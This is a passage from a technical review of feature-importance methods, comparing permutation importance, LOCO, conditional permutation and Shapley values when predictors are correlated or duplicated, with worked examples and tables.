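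Strobl and colleagues give two explanations. One is that trees choose correlated variables too readily. At the first node, a tree evaluates each variable alone. X4 has a weight of zero, but its correlation with the other three variables gives it a covariance with the outcome of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. X5, which does affect the outcome, has a covariance of −5. The forest therefore uses X4, so a positive score for X4 correctly describes the forest and misleads only someone who wants to know the weights in the true equation.

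Their other explanation is that shuffling breaks a variable's link with the other variables as well as with the outcome, so a positive score might reflect the loss of either link. But the correlation with other variables matters only if the variable affects the model's predictions for some inputs. In a linear model, a variable with a weight of zero scores zero however strongly it correlates with the rest, because shuffling its values doesn't change the predictions.

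Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, attribute the inflation to models' predictions in regions where they have no training data. For example, if a model uses sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status creates pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them count towards the score. Altmann, in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, found similar rows after shuffling the day of the week in bicycle rental data, such as an ordinary Wednesday recorded as a non-working day.

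*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, traces the effect in a random forest. The outcome was X1 plus a little noise, and X2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with X1. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on X1 where there were data, but on both variables away from the data.

In a simplified example, X1 and X2 both run from 0 to 1 and are nearly equal in real cases, so a tree can split on X2 almost as successfully as on X1. Shuffling X2 might move a case from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). Trees that split on X1 still predict about 0.1, but trees that split on X2 now predict about 0.9. If half the trees split on each variable, the forest predicts about 0.5. The error of 0.4 counts as importance for X2, even though X2 has no effect on the outcome.

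Neural networks extrapolate differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that predictions varied from network to network much more away from the data than near it. This variation adds to the squared error after shuffling, which raises the variable's score.

They then tested the effect on rankings with ten variables, two of them correlated. Five variables, including the correlated pair, had a weight of 1 in the true equation, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. With 2,000 cases and no correlation, forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the variables correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked the pair above the three other variables with the same weight, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still ranked all ten correctly. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only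 reduced it when the correlation was strong, even at 5,000 cases.

### Which effect dominates

The two groups of results seem to contradict each other partly because they hold different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each variable's covariance with the outcome and let the weights change. Strobl and colleagues, like Hooker and colleagues, fix the weights, so the covariance rises with the correlation. For two variables with variance 1 in a linear model, the two approaches give:

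| Correlation | Covariance if each weight is 1 | Score | Weight if each covariance is 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scores fall by almost three quarters at a correlation of 0.9 if the covariances are fixed, but do not change if the weights are fixed. Any increase must therefore come from how a more flexible model learns and extrapolates.

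Adding a second measurement of a variable already in the data resembles the fixed-covariance case. Altmann's example is a model that predicts heart attacks from yesterday's weight and then also receives today's. The second weight adds almost no new signal, so the two weights share the importance that one had before, and both scores fall. The larger the group, the faster its members' scores shrink, and the scores can reach zero if the model predicts by vote and the score measures accuracy. The breast cancer data combine all of these conditions.

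Exaggeration is more likely when the model is flexible and a few correlated variables each have their own effect. Altmann simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome was the sum of four variables, two of them correlated. In random forests, once the correlation rose above 0.5, the correlated pair had an average rank of about 1.5 and the independent pair about 3.5, although all four had the same weight. Support vector machines, which are also flexible, showed the same pattern more weakly, while linear models gave all four similar scores. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated variables with effects in the same direction form a stronger joint signal. A forest splits on that signal more often and fits it more closely than it does an independent variable, which raises both correlated variables' scores.

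Bénard and colleagues show mathematically how one score can mix these influences. With unlimited data, and provided that every combination of values can occur, the usual permutation importance of a variable is the sum of three parts:

- the explained variance that the best model would lose without the variable;
- the variance in the model's output when the variable moves independently of the others;
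- a shift in the average prediction for given values of the other variables, which is zero if the variables are independent.

For two variables with variance 1, weight w and correlation c, these parts are w²(1 − c²), w² and w²c², which always add up to 2w². At c = 0.9 they are 0.19w², w² and 0.81w², so less than a tenth of the score is information that the other variable could not supply. As the correlation rises, the first part shrinks and the third grows by the same amount, so the redundancy can't be seen from the total alone.

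The same calculation casts doubt on a proposed test for exaggerated importance. *TRIP* (2025) compares ordinary permutation importance with the score from shuffling values only among cases that are similar on the other variables. In its simulations, correlated variables scored much higher under ordinary shuffling, while independent ones scored about the same under both, and it attributes the gap to extrapolation. But a linear model that matches the true equation everywhere has no extrapolation error, and at c = 0.9 it still gives scores of 2w² under ordinary shuffling and 0.38w² under the restricted kind.

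Whether a high score for a correlated variable is a mistake depends on how the score is used. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues repeated Strobl and colleagues' simulation and found almost no inflation when none of the variables affected the outcome. They argue that the extra importance may even help in genetics. Markers close together on a chromosome tend to be correlated, so a cluster of high scores can point to the region containing the variant that matters. The extra importance is less helpful when the aim is to identify the one marker with an effect.

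The two effects also cause opposite mistakes when someone uses one fixed ranking to choose variables. If copies shrink the scores, the procedure deletes informative variables too early, as in the satellite data. Hooker and colleagues warn that if extrapolation inflates the scores, the procedure may keep several nearly interchangeable variables and delete independent ones that would have helped more.

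How a model responds to impossible cases is a fact about the model, and it matters to an auditor if a broken sensor or a data-entry error could produce such a case. Hooker and colleagues say they address a different question, whether the score is a good estimate of what shuffling would give if applied to the true relationship.

Several researchers have tried to keep the shuffled cases realistic. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three ways of restricting the shuffle, which identified the important variables much more reliably than unrestricted shuffling in its tests. But keeping the cases realistic again hides the importance of redundant variables. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) shows that shuffling a variable only among cases with similar values of a highly correlated one avoids most of the extrapolation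 but makes the variable look less important than it is. If the variable has an exact copy, the only realistic replacement for a value is the value itself, so the prediction cannot change and the score is zero.

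## Retraining without a variable, and conditional importance

Two common methods measure what a variable adds without feeding the model impossible cases. Retraining importance, or LOCO, deletes the variable and trains a new model. Conditional permutation keeps the original model but replaces the variable's values with ones that are plausible given the other variables. With squared error and enough data, the two methods give the same score, apart from a factor of 2. That score is zero for any variable that has an exact copy.

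### Deleting the variable

LOCO compares the two models' errors on test cases. Scoring all p variables takes p extra rounds of training, one for each variable left out. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, adds that it is unclear whether to retune the learning algorithm's settings each time. Retuning takes more computation but gives a better idea of how well one could predict without the variable.

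The chapter's example is a random forest that predicts bike rentals from the weather and the calendar. Temperature was one of the two most important variables. After Molnar added an exact copy of it and retrained the forest, both temperature variables had almost zero importance.

LOCO compares two separately trained models, so it describes what a learning algorithm can do with the data. It is a poor tool for an auditor who wants to know whether a particular model uses temperature, since the second model was trained without that variable.

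### Redrawing the variable given the others

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation for random forests in 2008. The idea is to replace each value of a variable Xj with a random draw from its distribution given that case's other variables. That distribution is usually unknown. A common way to approximate it, which Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) analyse in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, has four steps:

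1. Train a regression model that predicts Xj from the other variables.
2. Calculate each case's residual, which is the actual value of Xj minus the predicted one.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them to the predicted values.
4. Run the original model on the altered cases and measure the rise in error.

Suppose two thermometers always agree to within about 0.1 °C. Ordinary shuffling could pair a reading of 30 °C from one with a reading of 5 °C from the other. Shuffling the residuals would instead pair the 30 °C reading with one such as 29.9 °C or 30.1 °C.

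This also takes p extra models, but they can often be simple. If the variables are jointly normal, for instance, a linear regression is exactly right. These models don't need the outcome, so they can be trained on unlabelled cases.

The shortcut assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever values the other variables take. *LUCID* (2026) gives an example where they do not. X2 is standard normal, and X1 is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation equal to the absolute value of X2. When X2 is 0.1, realistic replacements for X1 should have a standard deviation of 0.1, but residuals pooled from all cases have a standard deviation of 1. In this example the errors cancel over the whole dataset, so the global score is right, but the scores for single cases are wrong however many replacements one draws.

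Shuffling only among similar cases avoids the need for regression. But *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* points out that with many other variables, few cases are similar on all of them. The groups then have to be broad, and shuffling within them again produces unrealistic combinations.

### The shared target and the factor of one half

Let m(X) = E[Y | X] be the best possible prediction of the outcome Y from all the variables, and let X₋ⱼ stand for all of them except Xj. Without Xj, the best prediction is the average of m(X) over the values Xj could take given the others, or E[m(X) | X₋ⱼ]. Under squared error, losing Xj raises the error by the average squared difference between these two predictions:

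E[(m(X) − E[m(X) | X₋ⱼ])²] = E[Var(m(X) | X₋ⱼ)]

This is the target of LOCO. It measures how much the best prediction still varies when every other variable is fixed.

Conditional permutation redraws Xj given the other variables and compares the new prediction with m(X). Given those variables, the two predictions are independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice the distribution's variance. Deleting Xj replaces m(X) with the mean of that distribution, which gives an average squared difference equal to the variance. Halving the conditional permutation score therefore gives the LOCO target.

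Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion also consider averaging the model's predictions over k redraws before measuring the error. The factor is then 1 + 1/k, which is 2 for one redraw and 1.01 for a hundred. Their result corrects a theorem by Hooker and colleagues in which the two scores were equal. *Disentangled Feature Importance* notes that the scores may differ under other measures of error.

If X1 has an exact copy, fixing the copy also fixes X1, so X1 scores zero however strong its signal and whatever its weight.

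Two variables can also both score zero when only one of them determines the other. In a variant of another example from *Disentangled Feature Importance*, X2 is symmetric around zero, X1 is the square of X2, and the outcome depends only on X1. X1 scores zero because X2 determines it, and X2 scores zero because it adds nothing once X1 is known.

For a numerical outcome, a LOCO target of zero under squared error means only that Xj does not change the average outcome given the other variables. It might still change the spread. When the outcome is one of two classes coded 0 and 1, m(X) is the probability of class 1, so a zero means that Xj adds no information about the class given the other variables. Under log loss, the LOCO target is the conditional mutual information between Xj and the class given all the other variables. This is the last term in Louppe's formula for totally randomized trees.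 Louppe's score averages this term with terms for smaller sets of known variables, where a copy still gets credit.

### How fast the score shrinks

In a linear model where Xj has weight b, the target is b² times the variance of Xj given the others. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, worked out how it shrinks when p variables are all equally correlated. Each variable is the sum of its own independent standard normal variable and D times everyone else's. At D = 0 the variables are independent, and as D approaches 1 they become copies. Bladen and colleagues take the square root of each score, which puts it on the same scale as the weight:

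- Permutation importance: b√(2(1 + (p − 1)D²))
- LOCO: b(1 − D)√(1 + c), or roughly b(1 − D)

Here c is the fraction of the removed variable's weight that each remaining variable gains after retraining. It rises from 0 when the variables are independent towards 1/(p − 1) as they become copies of each other. Bladen and colleagues conjectured their formula for c and supported it with simulations, but it follows from ordinary regression. With unlimited data, c is the weight each remaining variable gets in the best linear prediction of the removed one.

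For three variables with b = 1, the formulas give:

| D | Correlation between variables | Permutation importance (square root) | LOCO (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 2.29 | 0.12 |

Permutation importance rises here only because a larger D increases each variable's variance. If the variables are standardised and keep the same weights, it stays at 1.41.

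Bladen and colleagues tested the formulas with ten values of D from 0 to 0.99, 3 to 12 variables, and 20 to 2,000 cases. For each combination they simulated 100 pairs of training and validation sets, in which all variables had the same weight and the noise had a variance of 0.1. For LOCO they shuffled the variable in the training data before retraining, which estimates the same quantity as deleting it because the new model learns to ignore the shuffled variable. In linear regression the average scores matched the formulas closely. LOCO scores were too high when there were few cases and many variables, but a standard correction for sample size removed this bias.

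They then trained random forests on the same data. Permutation importance again rose with D and LOCO again fell, but the match was looser. The forests' LOCO scores tended to be too low when D was small and too high when it was large. Since the true relationship was still linear, these results show little about what happens when variables interact.

Gregorutti and colleagues fix each variable's covariance with the outcome, and their permutation scores fall as correlation rises. Bladen and colleagues instead hold the weights fixed, as Strobl and colleagues did, so their scores do not fall in this way.

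The LOCO score shrinks as two variables become more positively correlated, whether their weights or their covariances with the outcome are held fixed. If both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the score before taking the square root is 1 − r² when both weights are 1, and (1 − r)/(1 + r) when both covariances are 1. Both scores are 1 when the variables are uncorrelated, and they fall to 0.19 and 0.05 at r = 0.9.

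### In defence of a zero score

Some researchers think zero is the correct importance score for a redundant variable. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion propose as a minimal requirement that any importance score be zero exactly when the variable is independent of the outcome given all the other variables. Such a variable can be dropped without loss, and a scientist who reported it as a discovery might be reporting only its correlation with something that matters.

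In a simple example from the software package *xplainfi* (2026), two variables have a correlation of 0.8, and only the first affects the outcome. Conditional permutation correctly shows that the second adds nothing once the first is known.

The requirement also lets statisticians test importance with existing methods. A test of conditional independence assumes that the variable adds no information beyond the other variables, then checks whether the data contradict that assumption. LOCO and conditional permutation can both serve as the basis of such a test.

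This defence does not cover exact copies. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no variable is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated variables beforehand or choosing one representative from each group. Without that assumption, if the only useful variable were duplicated, no variable would count as important, even though the data would still predict the outcome.

Ordinary permutation importance also meets the requirement under their assumptions and with the best possible model. It gives a score of zero to the same variables as LOCO and differs only in how it scores the rest. For two variables with weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, ordinary permutation scores each at 2, while LOCO scores each at 0.02. So requiring a score of zero for variables that add nothing doesn't settle how much credit a near-copy deserves.

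Verdinelli and Wasserman call the shrinkage "correlation distortion". Their decorrelated LOCO divides it out, and *Disentangled Feature Importance* credits every variable that carries the signal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether it is a distortion depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information about a house's price. Someone measuring each one's unique contribution should discount both, but someone looking for useful predictors should not.

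### Two zeros do not mean that both can go

A LOCO score measures the effect of deleting one variable while keeping all the others. In the earlier example, two thermometers each measure a true temperature of variance 1 with independent noise of variance 0.1. Together they explain 95.2% of the variance in the true temperature, and either one alone explains 90.9%, so each has a LOCO score of 0.043. Deleting every variable that scored below 0.05 would remove both thermometers and leave us explaining nothing. If we instead deleted one and recalculated the scores, the other would rise from 0.043 to 0.909, and we would keep it.

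Molnar recommends this one-at-a-time procedure. In the bike rental example, deleting the copy of temperature restores the original data, where temperature was among the most important variables. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the same warning about variables that predict how much a treatment will help different people.

The mistake is harder to spot when nobody has added a copy on purpose. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked high on ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and retrained. The low rank shows that temperature could be removed with little loss of accuracy as long as the other 13 variables stayed, but not how many of those could be removed as well.

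### Estimating small scores

Near-copies have small true scores, so estimation errors matter more. A trained model does somewhat worse than the best possible model with the same inputs. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that LOCO's error is the difference between the full and retrained models' shortfalls, plus sampling noise. Suppose a variable's true score is 0.01, the full model's error is 0.03 above the best possible, and the retrained model's error is 0.01 above its own best. LOCO then gives −0.01. According to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), LOCO converges to the true score if both models approach the best possible predictions.

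Conditional permutation has an advantage when a variable adds nothing. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion proved in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that the variable's conditional permutation score goes to zero if either the model learns to ignore the variable or the redrawn values have the right distribution. They call this double robustness. In a linear setting with normally distributed variables, the bias for such a variable shrinks in proportion to 1/n² for n training cases, compared with 1/n for LOCO. In a harder simulation with 50 correlated variables and interactions between them, the LOCO scores of irrelevant variables varied more than their conditional permutation scores.

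Other recent work tries to reduce the computation LOCO requires. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) describes MPLOCO, which trains many small models on random subsets of the cases and variables. It then scores a variable without retraining, by comparing the average prediction of all the models with the average prediction of those trained without the variable. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) builds such a comparison into an ensemble that adapts over successive rounds.

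MPLOCO measures a variable's importance to its own ensemble, so it can give exact copies a positive score. Suppose the outcome has variance 1 and equals both X1 and its copy X2. Each small model has a 20% chance of including X1 and, independently, a 20% chance of including X2. Models with neither predict the outcome's mean. In the full ensemble, 36% of the models include X1 or X2, so the squared error is 0.64² = 0.41. Among the models without X1, only 20% include X2, so the error is 0.8² = 0.64. X1 therefore scores 0.23, although a single model retrained without it would predict just as well.

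### Tests and statistical power

Testing whether a variable's importance is zero is difficult because the usual methods fail when the true score is zero. They treat the estimated score as normally distributed, with a standard error estimated from the data. When the variable adds nothing, the part of the variation that those methods rely on vanishes. One remedy widens the confidence interval, and another measures the model's errors with and without the variable on separate parts of the data. Both make real effects harder to detect.

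Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion instead apply the Wilcoxon test, which compares the model's error on each case before and after conditional permutation and doesn't assume a normal distribution. They tried it on the breast tumour data from scikit-learn's example, where shuffling any one measurement made almost no difference. With the Wilcoxon test they found variables that improved prediction beyond what the others provided, while with the widened-interval tests they found none. The Wilcoxon test also controlled false positives on an artificial variable they had added as a check.

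These tests need cases that the model has not trained on, which leaves fewer for training. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) avoids holding out cases by redrawing the variable twice. The first redraw uses a prediction of Xj from the other variables, and the second uses a prediction from the other variables and the outcome. If Xj adds no information about the outcome beyond the other variables, knowing the outcome does not help to predict Xj, and the model's errors are similar under both redraws. Otherwise, the second redraw tends to be closer to the true value and to increase the model's error less. The test's exact guarantee against false positives assumes that both prediction rules are known. For estimated rules, the paper offers a convergence proof, a conjecture and simulations.

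In one of their simulations, the outcome was the sum of noise and an important variable with variance 1. Another variable was a near-copy, made by adding separate noise of variance 0.25 to the important one. The near-copy leaves at most a fifth of the important variable's variance unexplained. With 300 cases and 50 variables, the tests with widened intervals were too strict to be useful. The distilled conditional randomization test, a faster method, also had low power, because it first removes from the outcome everything the other variables can predict. When one of them is a near-copy, this removes most of the signal. Semi-knockoffs with five shuffles per case had the most power.

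The same loss of power occurs in ordinary linear regression. Bladen and colleagues showed that the square root of LOCO is proportional to the t-statistic, which is the estimated weight divided by its standard error. For a pair of variables with correlation r and fixed weights, getting the same t-statistic takes about 1/(1 − r²) times as many cases as it would if they were uncorrelated. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999, and no amount of data is enough when one variable is an exact copy of the other.

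*The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) measured this in simulations. With 100 cases, power fell below 80% at every effect size tested once the multiplier 1/(1 − r²) passed 14, which for a pair of variables means a correlation of about 0.96. With 10,000 cases, power stayed high for all but the smallest effects, even at a multiplier of 50. Failing to find an effect in a small study with near-copies is therefore weak evidence that a variable adds nothing.

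Better tests can recover only some of this power. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, explains that a test which stays valid under very broad assumptions cannot have power against every alternative. A test with narrower assumptions is usually more powerful if those assumptions hold. Testing correlated variables together, as *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) does, also increases power, but it then controls false positives for the group and not for its individual members.

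## Shapley values: how shared signal is divided

LOCO gives a copied variable no credit because it measures only what the variable adds when all the others are known. The Shapley value also counts what a variable adds when few or none of the others are known, so a useful variable and its copy can both get credit. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the variables are the players, and the value function v(S) gives the winnings of each set S.

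### The formula and its four axioms

For n variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over all sets of variables that leave out i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The weight is the probability that the variables in S, and no others, come before i when all n variables are in random order. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in v when i is added, if the variables are added one at a time in every possible order.

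Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko restate for explanations:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between v with every variable known and v with none known.
- Symmetry: if two variables would change v by the same amount whichever set they joined, their scores are equal.
- Dummy: a variable that never changes v scores zero.
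- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each variable's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Efficiency and symmetry are enough to prevent one of the failures of permutation importance. In an earlier example, a model predicted the class by majority vote over three copies of a coin flip, and shuffling any one copy did not change the prediction. When all three copies are 1, the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 1/2. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference, 1/2, and symmetry requires them to be equal because the copies play identical roles, so each copy gets 1/6.

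### Finishing the (1 OR 1) example

In the (1 OR 1) example that motivated Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, the first value revealed raises the expected answer from 3/4 to 1, so it gets the whole 1/4 and the second gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each variable 1/8.

They also derive the scores from interactions. Each value contributes 1/4 alone, and the two together also contribute 1/4. Without overlap they would contribute 1/2, so their interaction is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. The method divides an interaction equally among the variables involved, so each value gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

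The same method corrects the case where EXPLAIN gave every variable a zero. The class was A1 AND (A2 = A3), and the values (0, 0, 1, 0) raised the probability of class 0 from 3/4 to 1. Knowing either A1 or both A2 and A3 is enough to determine the class here. A1 therefore gets the full increase of 1/4 unless it comes after both A2 and A3, which happens in a third of the orders. Its Shapley value is 1/6, A2 and A3 get 1/24 each, and the irrelevant A4 gets 0.

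The drawback is the amount of computation. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average from a random sample of orders. Robnik-Šikonja includes this method, called IME, in the same software package as EXPLAIN.

### How copies dilute a score

Shapley values keep copies from scoring zero, but they can still rank each copy too low. Suppose three copies carry a signal worth 0.6, and a separate variable carries a signal worth 0.3 that simply adds to it. In each order of adding the variables, the first copy gets the full 0.6 and the other two get nothing. Each copy comes first in a third of the orders, so each scores 0.2. The separate variable gets 0.3 in every order, so it ranks first even though its signal is half as strong.

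The result is the same if the model adds up one term per variable and gives each copy a third of the signal. Each copy then contributes 0.2, whatever order the variables are added in.

Shapley values dilute importance less than permutation importance does. Each of k copies keeps 1/k of the original score, compared with 1/k² for permutation importance in a linear model. Someone who knows which variables are copies can add their scores to recover the 0.6, because the two signals are additive. If the duplicated variable overlaps or interacts with another, the sum can be wrong.

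### When copying changes a group's total

Suppose a blood test a and a scan b can settle a diagnosis, and settling it is worth 1. Each gets 1/2, whether either one is enough or both are needed. If we add a′, an exact copy of a, the three variables can be ordered in six ways. The table shows which variable settles the diagnosis in each order, and so gets the credit.

| Order | Either a or b is enough | Both a and b are needed |
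|---|---|---|
| a, a′, b | a | b |
| a′, a, b | a′ | b |
| a, b, a′ | a | b |
| a′, b, a | a′ | b |
| b, a, a′ | b | a |
| b, a′, a | b | a′ |

If either test is enough, copying the blood test raises its total score from 1/2 to 2/3, because the blood test or its copy gets the credit in four of the six orders. Each of the three variables then scores 1/3. If both tests are needed, copying lowers the blood test's total from 1/2 to 1/3, with 1/6 for each copy, and raises the scan's score to 2/3. Louppe's random trees gave the same scores as this second case when the class was X1 XOR X2 and X1 had a copy.

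This happens because the blood test's information becomes available as soon as either copy appears, and adding a second copy tends to make that happen earlier. Arriving earlier increases the blood test's credit when either test is enough and reduces it when both are needed. With k identical blood tests, the copies together get k/(k + 1) of the credit in the first case and 1/(k + 1) in the second. Nine copies would get 90% or 10% of the credit, although they carry the same information as one.

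*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for every case with two variables, a and b, and a copy of a, called a′. Let D₀ be what a adds when nothing else is known, and D₁ what it adds once b is known. Without the copy, a scores ½D₀ + ½D₁. With it, a and a′ together score ⅔D₀ + ⅓D₁. The total therefore changes by (D₀ − D₁)/6, and stays the same only when knowing b makes no difference to what a adds.

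They point out that if a sensitive variable has a non-sensitive copy, a fairness auditor who counts the copy as a separate variable will get different scores from one who does not, even for models that make the same predictions on all real data.

Splitting a variable into parts, unlike copying it, can raise its combined Shapley value. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers payments to people who supply data, where one supplier might pose as several. If suppliers A and B are both needed, each gets 1/2. If A splits into two identities and all three are now needed, each gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3. If A splits into k identities, all of them needed, its total rises by (k − 1)/(2(k + 1)). Similarly, encoding a postcode as two variables, both of which the model needs, could raise its combined score, whereas adding a copy of the whole postcode would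 lower it.

*Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) added two redundant variables and two irrelevant ones to a dataset without changing how the labels depended on the original variables. The Shapley scores of a neural network's inputs changed considerably, and adding up the scores of the redundant variables did not recover the original scores. The network had to be retrained with the extra inputs, so the change may come partly from the new model and partly from how Shapley values divide credit.

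Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use only orders that put causes before their effects. If a causes a′, then a always comes first and a′ scores zero. Kumar and colleagues state that the other variables then score the same as they would without the copy, but this is not true if all permitted orders count equally. In two of the three remaining orders, (a, a′, b), (a, b, a′) and (b, a, a′), b follows a. When both tests are needed, b therefore still gets 2/3, and a gets the 1/3 it would otherwise share with a′. Without the copy, a and b would each get 1/2.

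### Two ways to fill in hidden variables

All of these results assume that v(S) is given, but computing it from a trained model requires a value for every input, including the hidden ones. Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values take the hidden values from randomly chosen cases, regardless of the known values. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values use only hidden values that could occur alongside the known ones. The two methods agree when the variables are independent, but they can disagree completely about how much credit a copy gets.

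Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model that returns x1 and ignores x2. X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is its exact copy. For the case (1, 1), the expected outputs and Shapley values are:

| | Independent draws | Conditional expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output with only x1 known | 1 | 1 |
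| Output with only x2 known | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0 | 1/4 |

With independent draws, x2 gives no information about x1, so x2 gets no credit. With conditional expectations, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, which determines the output, so the two variables share the credit equally.

The difference is even clearer with other models that make the same predictions on real data. For ½x1 + ½x2, both ways of filling in values give each variable 1/4. For 10x1 − 9x2, independent draws give 5 and −4.5, while conditional expectations again give 1/4 each. Conditional expectations depend only on the model's predictions for cases that can occur, so they cannot show how much a model relies on each of two exact copies.

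An unused variable can get credit if it is correlated with a used one, even if it isn't an exact copy. If X1 and X2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the model returns x1, the conditional Shapley value of x2 is ρx2/2. When x1 and x2 both equal 1, x2 gets 25% of the credit if the correlation is 0.5 and 45% if it is 0.9.

When the model uses both variables, correlation brings their scores closer together. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated the model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), where independent draws give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If only the last two variables are correlated, with correlation ρ, their conditional scores are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, and both approach 2.5 as the variables become copies.

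### Faithful to the model

Janzing and colleagues defend independent draws on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, however the measured quantities affect one another in the outside world. To find the effect of an input, one should set it to a value and leave the other inputs at their usual distribution. Setting x2 to 1 tests what the model does with x2 because it leaves x1 unchanged. Merely observing x2 = 1 does not test this, because the observation also gives us information about x1.

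Conditional expectations can also mislead someone checking that a model ignores a forbidden variable. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model gave seven variables a weight of zero, yet all seven received nonzero conditional Shapley values. The dummy axiom still holds because it applies to v, and conditioning on an unused variable can change v even though changing that variable's value never changes the model's output.

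They also found that conditional scores can break down when estimated directly from the training data. Suppose no two patients share a value on any measurement. Knowing any one measurement then identifies the patient, so the first variable in every order gets all the credit. All ten variables therefore have the same score, regardless of the model. A tiny amount of random noise is enough to make all values unique. Averaging over similar patients avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

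Chen and colleagues tested the two choices on a linear model that predicted loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. The researchers expected this result, and it is almost mathematically certain for a linear model. The Shapley value from independent draws is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where wᵢ is the variable's weight and x̄ᵢ its average, and this is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the average replaces xᵢ. The experiment shows that scores from independent draws suit an applicant who can change one input without changing the others, but many real changes, such as earning more, would affect several inputs at once.

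### Faithful to the data

Independent draws create impossible cases, just as shuffling does. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with inputs X1, X2 and their product X3. Filling in X3 independently produces cases where X3 does not equal X1 times X2, and the model's outputs for those cases affect the scores. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on artificial ones, so the explanations made them look fair.

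Aas, Jullum and Løland raised a similar objection in risk management. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they argued that independent draws can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated variables.

Covert and colleagues argue in *Explaining by Removing* that conditional expectations are the only choice consistent with the axioms of probability. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, someone who knows that x2 = 1 also knows that the model will return 1, but independent draws give an expected output of 1/2. That is the correct expectation when an operator sets x2 to 1, but not when an observer sees that x2 = 1.

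The observer's view can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, conditional expectations gave it credit because it correlates with variables in the model. If the omitted variable were a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, this credit could alert an auditor that other variables were standing in for it. It would not show that the model had access to the characteristic, and Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can also find such stand-ins.

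Their main example of an application that needs conditional expectations is finding genes that affect a drug response. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Ranking by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by values computed from independent draws. Conditional expectations can give some credit to genes that the lasso arbitrarily dropped from a correlated group.

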